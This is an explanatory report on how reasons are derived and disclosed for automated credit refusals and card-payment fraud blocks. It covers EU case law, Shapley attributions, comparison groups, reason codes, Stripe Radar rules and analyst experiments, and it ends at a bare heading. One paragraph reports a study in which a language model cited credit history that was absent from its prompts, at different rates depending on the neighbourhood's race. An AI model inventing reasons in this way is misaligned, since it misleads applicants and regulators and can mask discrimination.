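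*CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, reports that the proposal for this rule, published in November 2025, drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and that the final version had an effective date of 21 July. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups challenged the rule in federal court, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, which helps represent them.

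A CFPB rule of 1 May 2026, described on the agency's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, also removes the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report about small-business credit. This will make it harder for regulators and researchers to compare the reasons that different lenders give. The rules on notices to business applicants are separate from this reporting. States can add requirements, and Colorado's amended law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027.

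### When a European score counts as the decision

In European law, the first question is whether an automated system made the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. People subject to such decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rules are difficult to apply to credit because one company often calculates the score and another refuses the loan.

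The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

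The CJEU held that a credit score is a decision under Article 22 when it plays "a determining role" in granting credit. It relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. A bank that refuses everyone below a certain score is applying a threshold rule, but the court treated the score as the decision.

The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't demand that SCHUFA explain the logic behind her score, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The bank could therefore explain its own part truthfully without telling her why she had scored badly.

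This kind of scoring is therefore prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies. In its press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the CJEU explained that the German court must decide whether German law contains a valid exception.

The ruling gives no figure for how often a refusal must follow a low score before the score is "determining". The CJEU relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the scores and did not examine lending practice itself, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, noted. A bank that approves a third of its low-scoring applicants after a careful review could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it.

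If the three applicants had applied to a European lender, Ana's refusal would easily fit the ruling, because her score alone led to it. Cara's position would be less certain, because an officer who seriously considers the whole file could be the one making the decision, with the score as one influence among several. Article 22 might then not apply to Cara's score at all, although US law would entitle her to reasons drawn from it.

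### The procedure actually applied

Once Article 22 applies, the explanation has to describe the real process. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began with a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator refused the customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The information it sent her, including a score, indicated very good credit.

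The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that the agency's account didn't match the facts. On that account, CK should have had no trouble getting a €10 contract. The court appointed an expert, who recommended giving her the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

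The CJEU ruled that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. It must also show people which of their personal data the system used. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. If the Vienna court confirms that the real assessment differed from the one shown to CK, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure behind the real one.

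The CJEU also suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough in a case like this one, with the company telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This could be more useful than a US notice that lists only "length of residence", because "You would have got the contract if you had lived at your address for two more years" gives a direction and an amount. Someone with access to the system can test the claim by changing that one input and rerunning the assessment. Even a true counterfactual, though, doesn't show whether a written rule or a learned model produced the result.

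CK herself may still be unable to check what the company tells her. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list of minimum information. When a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't have a general rule denying access to trade secrets, as Austrian law did. This leaves much of the checking to courts and authorities, which can compare an explanation with the system's records only if they obtain the records and have the expertise to read them.

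### Decisions in which a person also took part

Newer EU law gives more people in Cara's position a right to an explanation. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender to explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and to review the decision. A lender that uses a score and a loan officer would therefore have to explain how the score was used in the assessment, whether or not the score played a determining role.

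Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. The Act as passed in 2024 set this right to start on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission later proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. A person can ask for an explanation of the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. A lender couldn't explain that role by quoting its written rules if a learned score had determined which applicants failed them.

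## Credit refusals: how reasons are drawn from a learned score

A lender that refuses someone because of a learned score must derive its reasons from the model. In a traditional points-based scorecard, each fact about the applicant adds or removes a fixed number of points, so the lender can easily see where the applicant lost the most. A boosted-tree model or a neural network has no such list of points, so the lender must work out how much each input contributed to the applicant's score, then reduce the result to four or five short phrases. Different choices at either step can give the same person different reasons.

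Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, set out a method for drawing the reasons for a refusal from a learned score. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the method. Their paper includes the case of a refused applicant, which readers can follow from the score to the letter.

### From the score to a gap

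The model in their example estimates the probability that a credit card applicant will default. It uses ten facts, such as how long the person has had credit and how many lenders have recently checked their credit record. The data are simulated to resemble US credit records. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated probability is above 25 per cent, and this applicant's is 29.4 per cent.

An explanation needs someone to compare the applicant with. Nair and colleagues use an artificial applicant, set at the 75th percentile of each input, whose probability of default is only 1.6 per cent. They then ask what accounts for the difference between the two, measured in log-odds:

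log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of default, so higher log-odds mean more risk. The refused applicant has log-odds of −0.88 and the comparison applicant −4.12. An attribution divides this 3.24 difference in the model's output among its inputs.

### Dividing the gap

If a model adds up a separate effect for each input, an input's share is the difference between its effects for the two applicants. Most machine-learning models also contain interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Nair and colleagues divide these joint effects among the inputs using Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among its players.

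The calculation starts with the comparison applicant's record and replaces its values with the refused applicant's, one input at a time, noting how much the log-odds change at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs and averages the changes for each input. In symbols, the share of input k is

E_k = Σ [ |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ f(S and k) − f(S) ]

K is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out k. f(S) is the model's log-odds for a record with the refused applicant's values for the inputs in S and the comparison applicant's values for the rest. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before k.

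Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. If the two factors are changed one at a time, the log-odds don't change until the second step, so whichever factor is changed second gets the whole 4. Averaging over both orders gives each factor 2.

Nair and colleagues use a version called Baseline Shapley, which fills in the rest of each mixed record from a single comparison applicant. SHAP, a popular method with its own software library, averages over many records. The baseline version needs less computation, about a thousand runs of the model for ten inputs. In both versions the shares add up exactly to the gap being explained. They would still add up if the lender had picked an unsuitable comparison, so a matching total confirms only that the arithmetic is correct.

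Some mixed records describe people who could not exist. One might have four accounts past due but no money owed on them. The model has never seen such a person, and its output for that record may mean little, but it still goes into the average. Nair and colleagues therefore replace closely related inputs together. For the refused applicant, this gives five shares:

| Group of inputs | Share in log-odds | Percentage of the gap |
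|---|---|---|
| Age of credit | 1.925 | 59.4 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 1.173 | 36.2 |
| Balances | 0.126 | 3.9 |
| Use of available credit | 0.018 | 0.5 |
| Past-due accounts | 0 | 0 |

Some lenders first fitted a linear surrogate to the machine-learning model and drew their reasons from the surrogate. FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, developed its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) in discussions with large banks. The framework concludes that surrogates can't accurately measure how much each variable matters in the original model and "should not be used for generating adverse action notices", the formal name for refusal letters.

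### Whom to compare the applicant with

The table accounts for a gap of 3.24, but a 25 per cent probability is −1.10 in log-odds, so the applicant missed the cutoff by only 0.22. Three inquiries in the past year had added about 1.0, and the score rises almost linearly with inquiries, so one fewer would probably have led to approval. A letter based on the table would start with the age of the applicant's credit, which the applicant can change only by waiting.

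Both explanations are faithful, but they explain different things. The age of the applicant's credit is the main reason the model rates them as riskier than someone at 1.6 per cent, but the applicant presumably wants to know why they were refused rather than approved.

The official comments on Regulation B let lenders choose what to compare an applicant with. They describe comparing the applicant with people who scored at or just above the cutoff, or with all applicants, and they allow similar methods. According to FinRegLab, some lenders measure from the highest possible score, which means they do not have to adjust the method whenever the cutoff moves. Many SHAP tools use a random sample of past records by default, but many lenders use approved applicants instead.

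Shanklin and colleagues argue that a comparison close to the cutoff better suits the letter's purpose, which is to explain why the lender refused this person instead of approving them and to show where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a comparison, although their example doesn't use one.

The choice of comparison group matters even among people who narrowly passed. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto, who also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper, and Burakov (2026) ran five simulations of 300,000 credit records each. In each simulation, a boosted-tree model refused the riskiest 20 per cent, and they calculated Baseline Shapley shares for 400 refused applicants. They compared each applicant first with 50 randomly chosen people who had narrowly passed, then with the 50 narrow passers whom the model's trees treated as most similar.

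Switching between these comparison groups changed the main reason for 32 per cent of refused applicants. Because the data were simulated, Sudjianto and Burakov knew the true risk of every record. Using it in place of the model's estimate, with the same comparison group, changed the main reason for only about 7 per cent. The choice of comparison group therefore affected the main reason much more than the model's errors did.

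One extreme case was an applicant who had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53 per cent of the available card limit. Compared with the random group, late payment was the main reason for the refusal, because that group also used 53 per cent on average but only about half of its members had an overdue account. Everyone in the similar group had an overdue account, but they used only 27 per cent of their limits on average, so card debt became the main reason even though the applicant and the model were the same.

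### Grouping inputs into reasons

Lenders usually sort a model's inputs into reason codes, each with a standard phrase. FinRegLab describes a hypothetical applicant whose four largest Shapley values all concern late payments on bank cards or store cards over the past 30 or 90 days. Without grouping, the refusal letter would give four versions of one reason. Grouping them produces a single reason with a value of 0.7 and leaves room for high card use (0.2), large unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1). Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* describes a similar procedure at a lending company.

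The categories affect the ranking of reasons as well as their wording. A broad category combines the shares of many inputs, so it tends to rank above narrow ones. Two lenders using the same model could send different reasons if one groups late card payments with late mortgage payments and the other keeps them separate. FinRegLab warns that careless grouping can obscure how the model works, and that correlation alone doesn't justify putting two inputs in the same category.

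Researchers also disagree about how to calculate a category's share. FinRegLab would have lenders add up the Shapley values of its inputs. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that this total generally differs from the share the category gets when its inputs change together. In the Wells Fargo example the difference is tiny. The two counts of credit inquiries get 1.196 in total when they change separately and 1.173 when they change together.

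Changing related inputs together rather than separately can change the reasons given in a letter, though. Suppose that three facts raise the log-odds by 6 only when all three are present, and that two of them belong to the same category. If the calculation changes each fact separately, each is credited with 2, so the category gets 4 and the third fact gets 2. If it changes the two related facts together, the category and the third fact get 3 each. A fourth fact that adds 2.5 by itself would rank above the third fact under the first calculation and below it under the second. Changing related inputs together seems better, since it avoids some of the impossible records created by changing them separately.

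### Which reasons reach the letter

A real model may have dozens of inputs, so the ranking matters when only four or five reasons can be given. Shanklin and colleagues extend their example to show what a ranking by Shapley share can leave out. The applicant has a short credit history and high card use, which together add 4 to the log-odds. Late payments add 3 by themselves, and recent inquiries add 2.5. The letter has room for two reasons.

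| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves | In the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | no |
| High card use | 2 | 4 | no |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | yes |

The letter omits the two factors that would help the applicant most if corrected. If the credit record showed the wrong figure for card use, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

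One fix is to rank each factor by how much the log-odds would fall if it alone improved, but this can miss the factors that caused a refusal. Suppose a model adds a single penalty when either of two factors is bad, and an applicant has both. Improving one factor leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero and neither appears in the letter, even if the penalty caused the refusal. The Shapley method would assign half the penalty to each factor. The same problem arose with the hypothetical lender's 70 bankrupt applicants with low scores, because removing either the bankruptcy or the low score alone would not have changed the decision.

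Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law doesn't settle which ranking is right. The comments require the actual principal reasons but don't explain how to rank factors that act jointly. A lender doesn't have to disclose how much each factor counted, so a letter doesn't have to list the largest shares. The Shapley ranking makes sense if a principal reason is one that accounts for a large share of the gap. If the letter is meant to help people find errors and improve their chances, the effect of correcting each factor seems more relevant.

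They don't propose a replacement, but they ask anyone who uses the Shapley ranking for refusal letters to justify doing so. This is a fair reading of the comments, but it gives applicants little protection. Two lenders with identical models could send the same person different reasons, and both could show that their calculations were correct.

### Wording the letter

A short reason can mislead the applicant even when the ranking is sound. Models often learn that both very low and very high card use are risky, and that the safest borrowers are somewhere in between. FinRegLab notes that "credit usage too high" would be false for someone whose low usage raised their estimated risk. The lender could write only "credit usage", but many people would assume that theirs was too high.

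The extreme case in Sudjianto and Burakov's study has the same problem. The applicant had held credit for more than 24 years, yet credit age was the second-largest contributor to the refusal when measured against the random comparison group, because the simulation deliberately treats newer borrowers as safer when card use is high. A lender could truthfully give "length of credit history" as a reason, but the applicant would probably conclude that 24 years was too short.

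Researchers have also had language models write the letters. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned SHAP values into a letter to a loan applicant from a German credit dataset. The letter gave the 48-month repayment period as the main reason and compared it with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. The study rated the letter fully faithful because it correctly reproduced the values, directions and order of the SHAP results. This rating measures how well a letter matches the SHAP results, so a letter could be rated fully faithful while repeating a poor choice of comparison group.

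A language model that both makes a credit decision and explains it can invent reasons. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested language models on real mortgage applications, changing only whether the home was in a white or a minority neighbourhood. The prompts contained no credit information, but one model, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, cited credit history for Georgia applications 52.6 per cent of the time when the neighbourhood was Black and 45.9 per cent when it was white.

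### Testing the reasons

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study with FinRegLab first published in 2022, was an early large test of explanation tools for lending. It evaluated products from seven technology companies and several open-source tools. In one test, the researchers changed the inputs that a tool had identified as important and measured how far, and in which direction, the applicant's score moved. Some tools reliably found the important inputs and others didn't. Many of those that used SHAP did well, but some did not, so a lender can't assume that its own tool works just because it uses a respected method.

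FinRegLab's 2026 framework adapts this test to reason codes. For each reason in a refused applicant's letter, the lender replaces all the inputs in that category with those of a randomly chosen low-risk applicant and runs the model again. The score should improve, and the reason should move down the list. The change in rank is a weak test, because an input that no longer differs from the comparison group leaves almost no gap to explain. The change in score is more informative because it comes directly from the model.

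The framework also suggests changing the categories left out of the letter, to see whether any would have improved the score more. This test would reveal the omission in Shanklin and colleagues' example, where improving card use alone lowers the log-odds by 4. It would miss a penalty that applies when either of two factors is bad if both are bad, because improving only one leaves the penalty in place. FinRegLab acknowledges that the test doesn't provide perfect ground truth.

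Reasons may also change when a lender retrains its model. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models to predict default on credit card accounts in Taiwan, using the same data and settings but different random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate. They ranked each model's 79 inputs by total SHAP value, and the customer's credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. The lowest-ranked inputs were also stable, but the ranks of some in the middle varied widely. One had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

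These rankings cover all the accounts together, so they don't directly measure how often one person's reasons would change. An input that ranks in the middle overall could still be someone's third or fourth reason. Models trained with different seeds can really use the inputs differently, so the variation in rankings doesn't mean that SHAP misdescribed any of them. A refused applicant might therefore get different reasons from two equally accurate models, with each set faithful to its own model.

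### The objection to picking out a few factors

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, criticise the practice of explaining a decision by highlighting a few factors, whether in counterfactual explanations or in the reasons given in US refusal letters. They argue that such explanations are useful only under assumptions that lenders rarely justify.

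One assumption is that a change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do. Someone with a low income might take a better-paid job, but this would reset their length of employment, which the model may also count. If they waited for a pay rise instead, both factors would improve, so a smaller increase in income might be enough.

Another is that the data alone can put unlike factors on a common scale, so that a lender can compare $5,000 of income with six months of employment. Shapley values avoid part of this problem by measuring both in log-odds, but log-odds don't show which change would be easier for a particular applicant.

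Barocas and colleagues also question whether an explanation can ignore the rest of a person's life, whether models stay the same over time, and whether models treat more of a given factor as always better or always worse. There is good reason to doubt the last two assumptions, because lenders retrain their models and very low card use carries risk.

Much of this concerns usefulness, and a faithful reason can be useless to the person who gets it. Their argument about power is more about faithfulness. A lender that reveals only part of its model chooses which part, and may choose in its own interest. To avoid disclosing a factor, it could look for a comparison group or a set of categories that moves the factor out of the top four, and every Shapley value could still be correct.

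The ban on omitting a principal reason gives limited protection against this, because the lender's choices help determine which reasons count as principal. A regulator could not detect the problem from the letters alone. The regulator would need to know the comparison group and the categories, and ideally rerun the model with different ones. Giving applicants more explanations would also reduce the lender's discretion, but Barocas and colleagues point out that enough explanations would reveal the model, which firms want to keep secret.

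### Models that are easier to explain

*Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* reports that lenders that use boosted trees argue that more accurate models reduce losses, and that regulators accept explanations produced after the decision if the lender has validated them. Other researchers reply that lenders could avoid much of the trouble by restricting what the model can learn.

A common restriction is monotonicity, where increasing a factor can only raise the estimated risk, or only lower it. Nair and colleagues imposed this on six of their ten inputs and argue that every credit model should have such constraints where experts expect a consistent direction. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. On new cases, the constrained neural network scored 0.797 and the unconstrained one 0.787, so the constraints did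 not reduce accuracy on this simulated data.

*Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) reports that unconstrained neural networks and boosted trees produced "nonsensical explanations" in every comparison, while constrained versions gave logical reasons that consumers could act on. The comparison included a commercial product, NeuroDecision, so the findings would benefit from independent confirmation.

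If a score is monotonic in late payments, more of them can only raise the risk, so the reason "too many late payments" can't have the direction backwards. Monotonicity doesn't solve the ranking problem, though. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, each bad factor only raises the risk, but the letter still omits the two that matter most to the applicant's chances. Monotonicity can also reduce accuracy when both extremes of a factor are risky. FinRegLab notes that some lenders handle this by using a separate variable for each extreme.

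An additive model removes more of the difficulty because it has no interactions. Each factor has the same effect regardless of the order in which factors are changed, so its Shapley share equals the change from correcting that factor alone, and the two ways of calculating a category's share give the same result. The comparison group still matters, because a share is always a difference from someone else's value. The lender must also choose categories and phrases, as with other models.

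Whether readable models are accurate enough depends on the data. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), a readable model with 10 inputs, 88.5 per cent fewer than before, performed about as well as a black box on Lending Club loans. Heile and colleagues' home-equity data gave a similar result. A lender can run the same comparison on its own applicants before it adopts a model with interactions. If the simpler model does as well, the lender has little reason to send applicants explanations that depend on how it chose to divide those interactions.

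## Payment fraud: rules written on top of a risk score

A lender has to give a refused applicant reasons, but a shopper whose card payment fails usually learns only that the card was declined. The shop or its payment company keeps a fuller record, which often names a written rule. That rule may fully explain the block, or it may only reflect a learned model's rating of the payment as risky.

### A card payment's path

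Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, screens those payments with a product called Radar. A learned model gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 100. According to Stripe's *Supported attributes*, a score of 65 or above is "elevated" risk and 75 or above is "highest", unless the business changes these cutoffs.

Written rules then act on the score and on other facts about the payment. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* describes four kinds:

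- Some request 3D Secure, an extra step in which the cardholder's bank may ask for confirmation. These run first.
- Allow rules let a payment through and override all the rules below.
- Block rules stop it.
- Review rules let it go through as normal but put it in a queue for staff to examine.

Radar's original default rules depend only on the model. One blocks payments at the highest risk level, and another sends those at elevated risk to review. A business can add up to 200 rules of its own.

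The scoring company FICO lists similar parts for Falcon, a fraud system it sells to banks: a scoring engine, a rules engine and a screen where analysts work through cases. More than 9,000 institutions contribute data to Falcon's models. The rules let a bank respond quickly to a new threat.

At one large online retailer, cutoffs on a learned risk score settled most payments, while the retailer's own heuristics picked extra cases for human review. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which scored payments from 0 to 1,000. The system approved payments below 500, which made up 82.1 per cent of the total, and rejected the 3.2 per cent above 617. Fraud analysts reviewed the band in between. The heuristics also sent them some payments from outside that band, amounting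 to 6.2 per cent of the dataset.

### What "blocked by rule" means in a log

Suppose a shop blocks any payment where the card's country differs from the shipping country. If the log records this rule and both countries, the explanation is faithful, because anyone can check the decision by hand and changing the risk model would not have changed it. The rule may still be a bad one, since it stops people from sending presents to relatives abroad.

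A threshold rule leaves a much less informative record. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* shows a sample entry for a blocked payment, with the reason "highest_risk_level", a score of 92 and a message that the charge was too risky. The entry can be accurate and still not explain to the seller why this payment scored 92 and another scored 40.

The rule does affect the outcome. Stripe provides a test card that always produces the highest risk level, and if a business has switched off the rule, a payment with that card isn't blocked for its risk level. But as with the lender's cutoff of 620, it makes more sense to treat the score and the cutoff as one component.

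Stripe is now permanently replacing the highest-risk rule as well, with settings that manage the blocking threshold automatically, according to its *Radar risk settings*. The business chooses a broad goal, such as maximum protection or maximum revenue. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* says that each control uses machine learning tailored to the business, though the business can still set the threshold for one of them. The fixed cutoff of 75 was a policy choice that a business could at least see and question. Under the new settings, machine learning influences both the score and the threshold for blocking a payment.

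Many rules combine a risk score with another fact. A business with a lot of foreign fraud might block all cards issued outside the US, but Stripe considers this too broad and suggests blocking them only if the risk is also elevated. Logging the result as a block on foreign cards would leave out half of the reason, because foreign cards with normal scores go through. Another built-in rule blocks payments that fail the check on the card's security code unless the model rates them as low risk, so two customers who both mistype the code can get different results.

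The score can affect a decision even when the rule named in the log doesn't mention it. In an example from Stripe, a shop allows US payments with normal risk, blocks high-risk payments, and blocks payments over $1,000. A $1,500 US payment with normal risk goes through because the allow rule takes priority over the $1,000 limit. If the model rated another $1,500 US payment as elevated risk, that payment wouldn't qualify for the allow rule, and the $1,000 limit would block it. A log that named only the limit would be accurate, but it would omit the score, which is the only difference between the two payments. To explain the block, the log would also have to record which allow rule the payment missed and why.

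A high-risk payment over $1,000 would trigger both of the shop's block rules, so removing either one would still leave it blocked, as with the lender's bankrupt applicants who also had low scores. At PayMongo, another payment company, the first matching rule decides the outcome, and the business sets the order of the rules. Moving one block rule above another could change which one is credited with a block without changing any decision.

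Two smaller features of Radar also affect how to read a log. A business can apply a new rule to only 5 per cent of the payments that match it, so two payments can meet the same condition and only one fails. Businesses can look up a rule's changes for only the past 180 days, so someone who checks an older block may find a rule with the same name but different wording.

FICO attaches reason codes to explain the score itself. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes how Falcon finds them. During training, an algorithm sorts each input's values into bins and records the typical scores of past transactions in each bin. When a new payment scores highly, the algorithm looks for the inputs whose bins have typical scores closest to the payment's score. For example, if purchases at a certain kind of shop usually score about 900 and this purchase scored 910, the kind of shop is a likely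 reason.

This is fast because the system only looks up stored figures, whereas Shapley methods rerun the model on altered records. But the typical score in a bin also reflects everything else about the payments in it, so an input could look responsible only because it tends to accompany whatever raised the score. These codes are better treated as leads for an analyst than as a faithful account of the model.

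### Why payers rarely get reasons

The usual argument for keeping the reasons for a decline secret is that they help attackers. A thief with a batch of stolen cards who learns that payments over $1,000 fail can try $999. Precise reasons are the most helpful to honest customers and thieves alike, while "risk too high" is of little use to either. PYMNTS's *Fraudsters Leave Patterns, and AWS Wants AI to Follow Them* (2026) reports that criminals can assemble attacks from commercially packaged software, spread them over many accounts and devices, and change them faster than banks can adapt. Swft's *Fraud & Risk Rules*, the manual for a checkout product built on Radar, tells sellers that shoppers never see that an order was blocked for fraud, only a standard message that their card was declined.

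Hiding the reason for a declined payment also hurts honest customers. Someone who mistyped a postcode won't know to check it, and may blame the bank when the shop's rule blocked the payment. *Explainable Fraud Detection with Deep Symbolic Classification* argues that fraud decisions need to be explainable if a customer disputes them, and that regulators and analysts also need to understand the process. Secrecy doesn't fully protect the rules either, since a thief can find a $1,000 limit by trying different amounts. But it makes the search slower and more expensive, because each attempt may use up a card and alert the bank.

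The argument works best for exact cutoffs and for messages shown at the checkout. It doesn't justify withholding the full record from a regulator or a court, which could examine it without publishing it. The CJEU took a similar approach to trade secrets in credit scoring.

A fraud system has to decide while the customer waits, so nobody can study the case first, and a slow explanation method would delay the sale. But the company can store the inputs and the model version, then work out a detailed explanation later if someone complains.

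A more serious difficulty is that people rarely find out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. The cardholder will probably dispute a fraudulent payment that goes through, but has nothing to dispute if the system blocks it. Lenders have a similar problem, because they don't see whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Stripe therefore estimates how many honest payments each rule blocks. It takes the blocked payments' risk scores and applies the false positive rates it has measured for those scores in experiments across its network. The evaluation of a written rule thus depends partly on the learned model. Suppose a shop notices a new scam that the model doesn't recognise and writes a rule against it. The blocked payments have low scores, so the estimate would suggest that the rule mostly stops honest customers. The experiments can make the estimates right on average for payments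 with a given score, but not necessarily for the payments that one rule blocks.

The law also requires less. In the US, Regulation B generally doesn't require reasons for refusing to authorise a purchase at the point of sale. The EU's second Payment Services Directive does require a payment provider that refuses a customer's payment order to give the reasons if possible, unless other law forbids it. That duty doesn't seem to cover a shop that blocks a payment before it reaches the customer's bank.

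The EU's AI Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit, so that category doesn't impose the Act's duties on record-keeping and human oversight or give people the right to an explanation under Article 86. The case for secrecy doesn't justify dropping the record-keeping and oversight duties, because a company could keep good records and have people supervise the system without telling attackers anything. The exclusion also depends on the system's purpose, so a lender that used a fraud score to judge whether someone could repay a loan would have trouble relying on it.

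The GDPR's rules on automated decisions could still apply to a fully automated block if its effects are serious enough. One failed purchase may not be serious enough, but losing access to an account probably would be.

### Whether explanations help fraud analysts

Analysts who review uncertain payments do get explanations. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested whether these help, working with three professional fraud analysts and the model that an online retailer was using at the time. The analysts first judged payments from the transaction data alone, then with the model's score, and finally with the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six inputs that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it.

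Three methods produced these lists. SHAP uses Shapley values. LIME makes small changes to a case and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. TreeInterpreter follows a case through each decision tree and records how the estimate changes at every branch.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with the same analysts and more realistic conditions. Half of the payments in the 2021 experiment were fraudulent, but this time the share was 15 per cent, the true rate among reviewed payments. Analysts could now pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and they saw 500 payments under each condition. The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random inputs and the other listing irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

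The researchers measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have brought in. They assumed that a missed fraud cost three times the purchase price and a wrongly blocked payment cost 0.8 times that price.

| Shown to analysts | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
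| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random inputs | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant facts | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

In 2021, seeing the score made analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. In 2022, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate, and explanations made no significant difference to accuracy or lost revenue. Analysts took significantly longer with SHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone.

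About 22 of the 28 seconds saved with the score came from analysts passing fewer cases to a senior colleague. The times for 2022 include a ten-minute penalty for each case passed on, and analysts did this with 5.9 per cent of payments when they had only the data and 2.2 per cent when they also saw the score. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since approving every payment would have been about 85 per cent accurate. The score mainly reduced wrongful blocks. Analysts caught about half of the frauds with or without it, so lost revenue hardly changed.

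The analysts were more confident with the real explanations. They were sure of 24 per cent of their decisions with the score alone, 27 per cent with SHAP and 36 per cent with LIME. The fake explanations made them less confident than the real ones did, so they could tell that something was wrong, but their decisions were about as good with either. Their confidence reflects how plausible the explanations were and would have been a bad guide to whether the explanations were useful.

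Neither experiment tested whether the explanations were faithful. But Jesus and colleagues found that, for the same payment and the same model, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared only 53 per cent of the inputs they listed. LIME listed the same input for 89.7 per cent of payments. An analyst's idea of why a payment looked suspicious would therefore have depended partly on which method the company had installed.

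With only three analysts, neither study can show how other people would respond. The analysts also saw the explanation methods one after another, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect they got better at ignoring explanations as the experiment went on. Feedback over several months might have taught the analysts to use the lists better.

*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) found that crime analysts often cross-checked the AI's suggestions against traditional behavioural analysis. In payments, *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examines a system in which an AI agent investigates each alert with a fixed set of tools, and cases are selected for human review partly based on disagreement between the agent and the fraud model. The paper defines auditability as the ability to reconstruct which model outputs, evidence and rules contributed to an outcome, so a log that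 gives only the name of a rule would not meet that standard.

### Old rules as labels for a network's concepts

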